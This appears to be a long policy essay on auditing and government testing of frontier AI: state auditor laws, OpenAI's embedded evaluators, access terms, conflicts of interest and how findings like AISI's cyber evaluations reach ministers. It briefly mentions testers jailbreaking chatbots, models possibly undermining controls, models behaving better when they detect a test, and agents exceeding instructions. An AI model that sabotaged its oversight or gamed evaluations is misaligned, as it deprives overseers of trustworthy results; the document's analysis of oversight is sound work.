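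Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to work out by January 2028 how it will designate IVOs. These differ from the IVOs in the original idea because the state certifies their expertise but doesn't set safety outcomes for them to enforce. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, describes the framework as voluntary, and no developer has to hire an IVO.

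A developer that does hire an IVO chooses which one and may pay it. The final text, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows payment "at reasonable market rates" but forbids any payment that depends on the result, such as a bonus for passing. The IVO could still lose the $18m of future business in the example, since a developer can leave the next year without giving a reason. Each IVO must, however, tell the state every year about changes in its funding that affect its independence. The agency must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will have a say in the criteria for the IVOs that check them.

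An early version of the law would have let courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That protection would have given developers a powerful reason to seek a lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court can treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI rules must join a public register, funded by fees from auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the conditions. Auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during an audit. Nobody who held a relevant post at the client in the past 12 months may take part. An earlier draft also banned auditors from joining the client for a year afterwards, but the final law lets them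 accept an offer as soon as the audit ends. Reasonable pay from the client does not count as a conflict of interest.

AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the client. The report must describe what the auditor couldn't see, which is valuable, but the law does not itself require anyone to publish it. An unpublished report may help a well-meaning company fix its problems, though outsiders can't use it to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

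Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires developers of the largest models with yearly revenue above $500m to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's law on frontier developers requires this. According to a summary by the software supplier Carahsoft, the developer selects and pays the auditor, who must have no financial interest in the company.

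The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but may impose confidentiality rules. The developer can change its auditor, but within 30 days of receiving a report it must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state emergency agency and the attorney general, which makes the report hard to hide.

The law requires each developer to write and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risks. The audit tests only whether the developer has complied, so one with a weak plan could pass. Levi and colleagues report that the maximum penalty is $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one. A company with revenue of $65bn a year takes in $3m about every 24 minutes, so bad publicity would probably worry it more than the fine.

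### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI selected its own first four evaluators and announced them on 16 November. They are Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and the non-profit METR. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Whether OpenAI pays the other three has not been confirmed.

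The terms differ widely. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether the company's models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's, since it will help debug training runs, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers.

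Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI has kept too much control over the assessment. In many cases the company approves each member of the outside team and chooses which employees they may meet. It can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article draws largely on what OpenAI and the assessors have published.

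Some of the terms protect the evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove findings that are confidential, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. thezvi calls the evaluators credible and welcomes the work, but judges that it falls short of Altman's promise.

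Apollo's right to describe the limits of its access helps readers judge a clean result. A finding of no sabotage means little if the team saw only a tenth of the records. But OpenAI made a separate agreement with each evaluator and can decline to renew any of them, so it is still choosing its own checkers, even if it has chosen well.

### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to put in place internal controls, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the process. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but that it is not legally enforceable.

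The accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Kumari in *US AI accord*, so each company picks its own. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Minimum standards for internal controls are also due by 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. OpenAI has linked its embedded evaluators to the accord, so a company could apparently meet much of the commitment through agreements it wrote itself.

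Professional auditors have criticised this freedom. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it a "giant loophole" in her headline and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by an auditor, warns that those who do the work properly can lose business to those who don't. Both auditors would gain from rules that favoured established audit firms, but their argument matches the example of the two IVOs, and people in an industry rarely tell the public that their peers may cut corners.

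### Letting the state assign auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which companies could not choose their auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. The researchers worked with the state regulator to test another system at about half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

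Under the old system, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The researchers tested several changes together, so they can't say how much random assignment contributed. Measuring smoke from a chimney a second time is also easier than finding out whether a model was hiding something.

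A version for AI could combine a levy with a public register like California's. The state would collect the levy, assign an auditor from the register, and send a government tester to repeat a sample of the checks. A developer could object to an auditor who had worked for its rival, but would have to give its reasons in writing. The developer would have no contract with the auditor to cancel, so the auditor would lose nothing by writing a harsh report.

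Gujarat had plenty of pollution auditors, but only a handful of groups can examine an unreleased frontier model. OpenAI's four evaluators also specialise in different things, so a random draw might send an expert in reading a model's internal workings to judge how a company monitors its staff. If a state also excluded everyone who had recently worked for a developer, it could have no qualified auditors left to assign.

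## Obtaining models and experts from the companies under study

Even an auditor that a developer can't hire or fire needs to see the developer's model. It also needs staff who understand how such models work, many of whom learned this at a developer. A government can't buy an unreleased model that the developer won't show it, and it can rarely outbid the developer for engineers.

### What each level of access shows

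Testers with access to the public interface type requests and read the answers as any customer would. They can prove that a model will do something dangerous by getting one example, but proving that it never will is much harder. A model that refuses to explain how to attack a water company's computers may be unable to explain it, or may only have been trained to refuse. The developer can also change the model between tests.

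Repeated attempts reduce the uncertainty. If testers make n independent attempts and the model never misbehaves, then at the usual 95% confidence level its true rate of misbehaviour is at most about:

3 ÷ n

If testers make 300 attempts without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar conversations. This estimate assumes that the attempts resemble real use, but a determined criminal will try things that the testers did not.

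A developer can also supply a version with some or all of its safeguards removed, which lets testers measure what the model can do. Suppose the ordinary version completes 2 of 100 dangerous tasks and the unguarded version completes 60. Safety then depends almost entirely on the safeguards, and anyone who gets past them could use the model for the other 58 tasks. Testers often do get past them. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, describes how AISI's testers got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. It adds that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

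Internal records include the developer's own test results, its notes on training, and logs of what the model did inside the company. They help testers decide how far to trust a good score. A model may score well because it saw the questions in training, or because it behaves better when it detects a test, and comparing its score with records of its ordinary work can reveal this. The AI Security Institute says that its collaborations give it "privileged access" to how companies develop their models, but it does not say which records it sees.

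The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Testers with their own copy can run the model without the developer watching and retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive. They can also study its internal workings and repeat an experiment after the developer withdraws the model from sale. But anyone who stole the copy could run the model too, so a developer may insist that testers work on its machines, where it can see what they do. Weights do not replace records, because scientists can't yet reliably predict a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights.

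### Terms that keep a tester independent

The time allowed limits what testers can conclude. If one trial takes two hours and the testers can run ten at once, they can finish 840 trials in a week or 3,600 in 30 days. With no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.36% after a week, but about 0.08% after 30 days. Extra time helps even more with inventing tests, since a team with only a week will mostly reuse its old ones.

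In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to assess some models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. Automation speeds up repeated trials, but it helps less when a team must work out what could go wrong with a new kind of model. An agreement should start the testing period when the testers have a working, nearly final version, and restart it if the developer then changes the model substantially.

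The testers should choose the tests and keep some of them secret. A developer that knows the questions can train its model on them, perhaps by accident, and one that can veto a test can avoid an embarrassing result.

A developer needs time to fix security flaws before testers publish them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days, and AI testers could use a similar deadline. Developers also won't show their training methods to someone who might pass them to a rival, so an access agreement should list what must stay secret and for how long.

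The right to publish is worth little if the developer can rewrite the report. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because METR had received sensitive information. The disclosure at least allowed readers to take this review into account. It would be better if the developer could point out errors but not block the report, and if the report could include the developer's remaining objections.

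### What the institutes have agreed with developers

The British government has published short memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They describe cooperation with AISI in general terms and are not legally binding. The detailed terms for AISI's tests of unreleased models are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much time it usually gets or whether a developer could block a report.

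AISI can still get very good access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

The American centre made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and it added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often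 give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing on classified systems.

That is deeper access than the public interface provides, but the announcement doesn't mention a minimum testing period or a right to publish, or specify which of the older terms changed. It describes the product improvements that follow from testing as voluntary, so a developer can apparently release a model despite a worrying result.

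NIST also describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. An office that wants companies to stay in contact may find it awkward to criticise them. The centre could reduce this problem by having different people handle contact with companies and criticism of them.

### Voluntary and compulsory access

The American centre's agreements and the scheme in Trump's June order both depend on the developers' consent. The EU has already made access compulsory, and Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, the American AI Security Act, would do the same in the United States.

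| | US executive order, 2 June 2026 | American AI Security Act, introduced 10 November 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the model | Federal agencies; the NSA's director decides which models count | NSA | European Commission, or experts it appoints |
| When | For up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners | Before release and after substantial changes; 30 days, plus a possible 30 | When the Commission asks, giving reasons and a deadline |
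| Can the developer refuse? | Yes | No | No; it risks a fine |
| Can the government stop or limit a release? | No | Generally, until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations | Yes, in the EU market |

Trump withdrew an earlier version of his order amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The law firm says the final version gives the government access for 30 days before deployment. Under the order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply.

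Agencies must create a classified test of models' cyber skills, and the NSA's director uses it to decide which models the scheme covers. A secret test is harder for a developer to train for, but outside scientists can't check whether it is good. Because the test measures only cyber skills, the scheme might miss a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order, though voluntary, builds significant institutions. A later government that wanted compulsory reviews would already have a test and people who knew how to run it.

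The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The order calls for nondisclosure requirements, but without the document outsiders cannot tell whether these would stop an agency from warning the public about a model. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

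Under the American AI Security Act, developers would have to give the NSA their models, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, MeriTalk reports. The agency would check whether the models could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons or serious cyber threats. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. That is a fair point about secret intelligence, but the NSA also spies on foreign networks, so it may see a model's hacking ability as an opportunity as well as a danger. It is also likely to keep much of what it learns secret.

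Any law on testing has to define which models it covers. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require Energy Department testing for systems above a set amount of computing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer can work out in advance whether a model will cross such a threshold, but a small, efficient model could be dangerous and still fall below it.

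A U.S. Senate bill from July (2026) avoids this problem by defining a frontier model by how well it performs tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition includes models that someone could modify to perform these tasks well, so a developer could not avoid it merely by training a model to refuse. However, someone may have to test a model to find out whether the bill's testing requirements apply to it.

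The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines on 2 August 2026. The Commission can first demand documents. If these aren't enough to determine whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model. It may ask for access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code.

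A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, though, so an evaluation may begin after millions of people have started using it. The Act also mainly covers models that a company places on the EU market. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, no EU body received the model, but AISI did, even though it had no legal power to demand it.

Compulsory access works better when the developer cooperates. A company that resents a demand can withhold anything officials don't specifically ask for, and they can't ask for records they don't know exist. But the legal power to compel access strengthens an institute's position even if the institute rarely uses that power. An institute that wants 30 days with a model will find it easier to get them if the law already guarantees 20.

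### Whether testers soften their findings

Suppose a developer lets an institute test four models a year. The testers find a serious flaw in the latest one and think that a blunt report would carry a 25% risk of losing access for three years. On average, the blunt report would cost them:

0.25 × 4 × 3 = 3 future evaluations

Testers might keep their access to a company's models by calling a flaw "notable" instead of "dangerous." Hiring honest testers doesn't solve this problem, because even those who care only about public safety could choose the milder word, believing that three more evaluations will protect more people than a stronger word in one report. That choice may be right once, but if they make it every time, they will stop warning anyone about dangerous flaws.

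The reply is that developers need the testers to be credible. Customers and ministers will learn nothing from a favorable report if they think the institute never writes an unfavorable one. They may also wonder what a developer is hiding if it shuts out an institute just after a critical report.

The developer would also lose free expert help. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that simulates attacks on models, said companies try to fix the problems his team reports and use its help to strengthen their systems. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

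This reply is convincing only if outsiders know who has access. If a developer quietly gave AISI two days instead of 20, its customers wouldn't notice. An institute could solve this by publishing, for each major model, whether it asked for access, which version it received and for how long. A developer with no legal duty to cooperate would then risk its reputation by refusing.

There seems to be no documented case in which AISI or its American counterpart, CAISI, softened a finding to keep its access, or in which a developer shut either out as punishment. The Associated Press article reports critics' fears about CAISI but no example. Companies still gave AISI models after it had found serious faults in earlier ones, which is reassuring. But outsiders would find it as hard to detect a finding softened to please a developer as one softened to please the White House.

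However, companies have withheld access for other reasons. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading developers had still not let the British institute test their models before release, despite what Sunak's government had announced at the Bletchley Park summit.

### The pay gap and the revolving door

AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 (roughly $190,000) a year. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5m per employee, roughly eight times as much, not counting salary. A few researchers get enormous awards, so most employees receive less than the average, and staff can't sell private shares whenever they like. Even so, few governments could pay anything close to that average.

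Some experts accept the lower pay. Davies joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* recommends the institute to senior researchers because their work there can affect policy unusually directly and they meet very senior decision makers.

People move in both directions between developers and government institutes. Irving and Leung had both worked at developers before AISI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give the pay to charity. The watchdog that reviews former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he left office, a period that ended in July 2026. He still says in public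 that companies can't be left to "mark their own homework".

Studies of other regulators give mixed evidence on whether such moves do harm. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. AI testers are in a similar position because they are also technical specialists who judge the work of possible future employers.

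Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that more regulators left for banks when enforcement was tougher. This suggests banks were hiring regulators for their knowledge of the rules rather than to reward leniency. AI developers could have either motive, so an institute should guard against favours without treating every departure as suspicious.

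Cultural capture can begin before an expert joins the government. When Irving left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do would fit better inside a developer. *Reflections on AISI* calls this a "bad take" and partly blames his "AI lab blinders". Irving thinks companies' safety research covers a fairly narrow range of ideas because of their better access to models, their cultural preferences and some groupthink. This is one person's account, but it describes the shared outlook that worried Kwak and suggests people can lose it after leaving a developer.

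Former developer staff don't all think alike. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, Irving said that AI development should already have slowed down. He also described a disagreement with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, that began when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei expected that a model trained to behave well would keep doing so as it became more capable, and Irving was less sure.

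### Resolution and competition from non-profits

Irving is no longer AISI's chief scientist, though he planned to continue as an adviser. He is now cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to align AI systems much more capable than people. It launched in June 2026 as Sequent, with founders from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, another research group.

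In July Resolution announced a $160m grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The base grant is $108m, and the other $52m depends on hiring and on how much computing the group needs, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient's chief executive called it the philanthropy's biggest grant for technical AI safety so far, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). At $10m a year, CAISSI would take 16 years to receive as much. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, which is probably much faster than a new appropriation from Congress would be.

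Resolution pays well above the norm at universities and non-profits, though it can't match developers' share awards. It hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Governments therefore have to compete for alignment researchers with philanthropies as well as companies. Another of the founders led strategy and operations for AISI's Alignment Project, according to MATS's profile *Alex Holness-Tofts*. Losing such people may be part of why AISI dropped its plan for a second round.

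The public may still benefit from their work. According to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the group will publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could help someone do harm. Its founders, who don't answer to a minister either, stayed outside the developers partly to be free to warn people if they find that alignment is too hard.

But Resolution also depends on others. Its only funder for now is Coefficient, which has received much of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of the early Anthropic investor Dustin Moskovitz. Resolution's founders hope that philanthropic money connected with OpenAI and Anthropic will soon reach non-profits like theirs. They also expect that developers may refuse to share their most advanced models with outside groups that lack strong security, so even with $160m, Resolution may not get access.

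Irving's advisory role creates another connection, because Resolution may want access to a developer's model while he advises AISI, which tests that developer's models. He doesn't need to give up the role, but AISI could publish which subjects he advises on and keep him out of decisions that affect Resolution.

### Rules for a small pool of experts

Suppose five people at an institute can test models for a particular biological risk. Two came from OpenAI, one from Anthropic, one from Google DeepMind and one from a university. If the institute banned everyone who had recently worked for a developer, only one tester would remain.

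Recusal sacrifices much less expertise. Each person stays out of decisions about a former employer, so three of the five could still test an OpenAI model and four could test an Anthropic one. US federal officials already follow a similar rule. For a year after leaving an employer, they normally stay out of matters in which it is a party, unless an ethics official gives permission. The two former OpenAI employees could still explain to their colleagues how a technical system works, as long as they didn't judge the result.

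Staff who test models should sell their shares in every developer (divestment), because recusal is not enough. Someone with Anthropic shares may gain when Anthropic's model passes a test, and also when OpenAI's model fails one. Selling can be difficult if the company is private, because its employees may have only occasional chances to do so. An institute could put a new recruit on other work until the next sale. US law also lets federal officials who must sell assets postpone the tax on their gains, which makes divestment less likely to deter recruits.

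A cooling-off period is a compulsory wait between jobs. It makes little sense before someone joins an institute, because an engineer's knowledge of the newest models may be out of date after a year. It makes more sense when someone leaves, since the patent study suggests that officials may favour a company that could hire them. Suppose ten testers a year left for developers, each earning £120,000, and AISI paid them to wait six months:

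10 × £60,000 = £600,000

That is less than 1% of AISI's regular budget. Recruitment might suffer more, because a young researcher may turn down a job that bars them from the best-paid work in their field for six months. The rule could cover only developers whose models the person had tested in the past year. Testers could then move immediately to a university, a non-profit or a company they had not examined.

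A public register of former employers, shares and outside roles costs little and excludes nobody, but it may not protect readers much. In an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was high. When these advisers had to disclose that incentive, they gave even higher figures, and the people they advised did not correct enough for the bias.

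An institute should therefore keep its rules requiring staff to sell their shares and stay out of certain decisions, and use a register to help outsiders check that staff have followed them. AISI and CAISI could start by listing, in each evaluation report, any tester who worked for the developer in the previous two years.

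## Getting findings to policymakers intact

An institute with good access to models and strict rules for its staff may still leave a minister misinformed, because a finding passes through many people between the test and the decision. Each may shorten it, delay it or leave something out, often for an ordinary reason, such as the minister having time to read only one page.

### From test to decision

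| Stage | What happens | How the finding can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Testers run the tests they have chosen | Nobody runs the test most likely to bring bad news |
| Uncertainty | Testers state how sure they are | They leave out a small sample or an unrealistic setting |
| Review | Colleagues, officials and perhaps the developer comment | Someone with an interest softens the wording |
| Publication | The institute releases a report | An official delays it or withholds it |
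| Synthesis | Experts combine it with other studies | They can use only published work, which may be old or one-sided |
| Briefing | An adviser cuts it to a page | The headline survives and the limits don't |
| Decision | A minister acts, or decides not to | The minister never sees the finding, or gives it little weight |

Suppose testers record one important caveat, that their practice network had no defenders, and it has a 90% chance of surviving each of the next five stages. The chance that it affects the decision is:

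0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

The caveat can disappear without anyone acting in bad faith. The institute can make this less likely by putting the caveat in the same sentence as the result, so that anyone who copies the sentence copies both. It can also send a tester to the briefing.

### The Mythos Preview evaluation

The AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, shows how a finding changes on its way to policymakers. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, called "capture-the-flag", a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

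The harder test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

With only ten attempts, the model's true success rate could lie anywhere between about 7% and 65% at the 95% confidence level, assuming the attempts were independent. AISI published the number of attempts as well as the averages, so readers can calculate this range.

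AISI also stated the larger uncertainties. The simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Other caveats suggested that the tests might understate the model's ability. It failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure did not prove that it was bad at attacking industrial ones. AISI also expected the model to do better with a larger computing budget.

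Journalists then chose which half of this to report first. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* led with the successful attack and gave the limits afterwards. Quinn began by writing that it was still unclear whether the model was a fundamental threat. Both accounts were fair to the evaluation, but a minister who read only one could have been alarmed or reassured, depending on which.

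The finding also aged quickly. In May AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A briefing note that listed Cooling Tower as a test the model could not complete was out of date within about a month.

In June, people were still arguing about whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is a good argument against treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it gives little reason to worry less, since both models could be dangerous.

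The evaluation gives little information about the later stages. It does not identify who outside AISI reviewed the text, which ministers or officials were briefed, or which decisions used the results. AISI did have short routes into government through Jade Leung's role as the prime minister's adviser and through the National Cyber Security Centre, with which it had published joint advice for defenders.

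Those routes make it plausible that AISI's test influenced British policy, but they do not establish it. To credit the test with a particular decision, someone would need both a dated briefing and a record of what ministers had planned before they read it.

Official tests seem to have mattered little to a decision in Washington about later Anthropic models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours. According to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter signed by five Democrats, the stated reason was an undisclosed security concern, later explained as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's refusals. The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days after imposing them.

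The department's own testing centre appears to have tested the model days before the order. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, and says the centre's evaluations had little influence on it. This is a journalist's reconstruction, which the officials involved might dispute. If it is right, the finding reached the government but had almost no effect, and better testing would not have changed that.

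### The American centre's halt in publication

The centre had published several model assessments before the summer of 2026. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart reported on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. After the Trump administration renamed it CAISI, it published assessments of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that November and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Both developers are Chinese.

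NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* shows how a politician can reshape a finding on the day it appears. It announced the first DeepSeek assessment, which compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates", although the same release called DeepSeek a leading developer whose models had helped drive rapid growth in the use of Chinese AI.

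In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out Trump's executive order on testing, according to unnamed people in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House gave no reason for the halt. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together.

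The article offers two explanations for the halt, and both may be true. Concern about national security grew after Mythos, and there was also a contest inside the administration, where some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. The article gives no indication that developers asked for the halt. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's power, perhaps because it preferred civilian testers it knew to security agencies that might slow its releases.

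Members of Congress objected before August, the month the Associated Press gave for their questions. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

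On 3 August the five Democratic senators wrote to ask what role the centre played and whether independent experts could take part in testing, but they did not ask about the halt. Ten days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked Lutnick why the administration had blocked the reports and requested an answer by 1 September (Khanna, 2026). He also asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, because it had reportedly stopped publishing those results even though Trump's AI plan had called for them.

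By then the centre had published again. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), released on 17 July, judged the Chinese model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from seven months earlier. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with AISI on Moonshot's newest model, followed six days later. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones and finished it once in ten attempts.

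The Kimi K3 report compared the model with unnamed American ones. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of writing attack software, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Readers can tell that at least one American model is much better at this than Kimi K3, but not which company made it. Testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the figures do not show what an ordinary customer could get from them.

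The Associated Press's November statement that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes advice that the centre issued with two security agencies on 16 October on handling AI agents that exceed their instructions. On 24 November, the centre asked for public comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The June order concerned model assessments, and both assessments the centre published in July were about Chinese models.

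Some of the centre's work now reaches the public through a company. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the centre, along with results for about 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The results are useful, but Meta, an AI developer, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Readers would have more reason to trust a comparison of Meta's models with its rivals' if the government had published it.

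### Weighing secrecy against scrutiny

Some secrecy is necessary. A report that explained how a model broke into a hospital's network could help a criminal repeat the attack. Even a simple ranking of models might help criminals choose which one to try first. Developers can also train for a test more easily once its questions are published. A security agency that has tested a model with classified information may be unable to publish anything without revealing how it gathers intelligence.

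These reasons justify withholding details more often than conclusions. AISI published success rates for Mythos Preview within a week of its announcement, without publishing instructions for an attack. The American centre did much the same for Kimi K3 days before Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. If both institutes could safely report on those models, citing security is not enough to justify a general ban on publishing assessments.

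Secrecy also affects some people more than others. A developer usually learns what the testers found in its own model, because it has to fix the faults. Officials with clearance learn it too, but a bank choosing a model does not, nor does a university researcher who might have noticed a mistake in the test. The developer can then advertise its own favourable results, knowing that outsiders cannot compare them with the government's.

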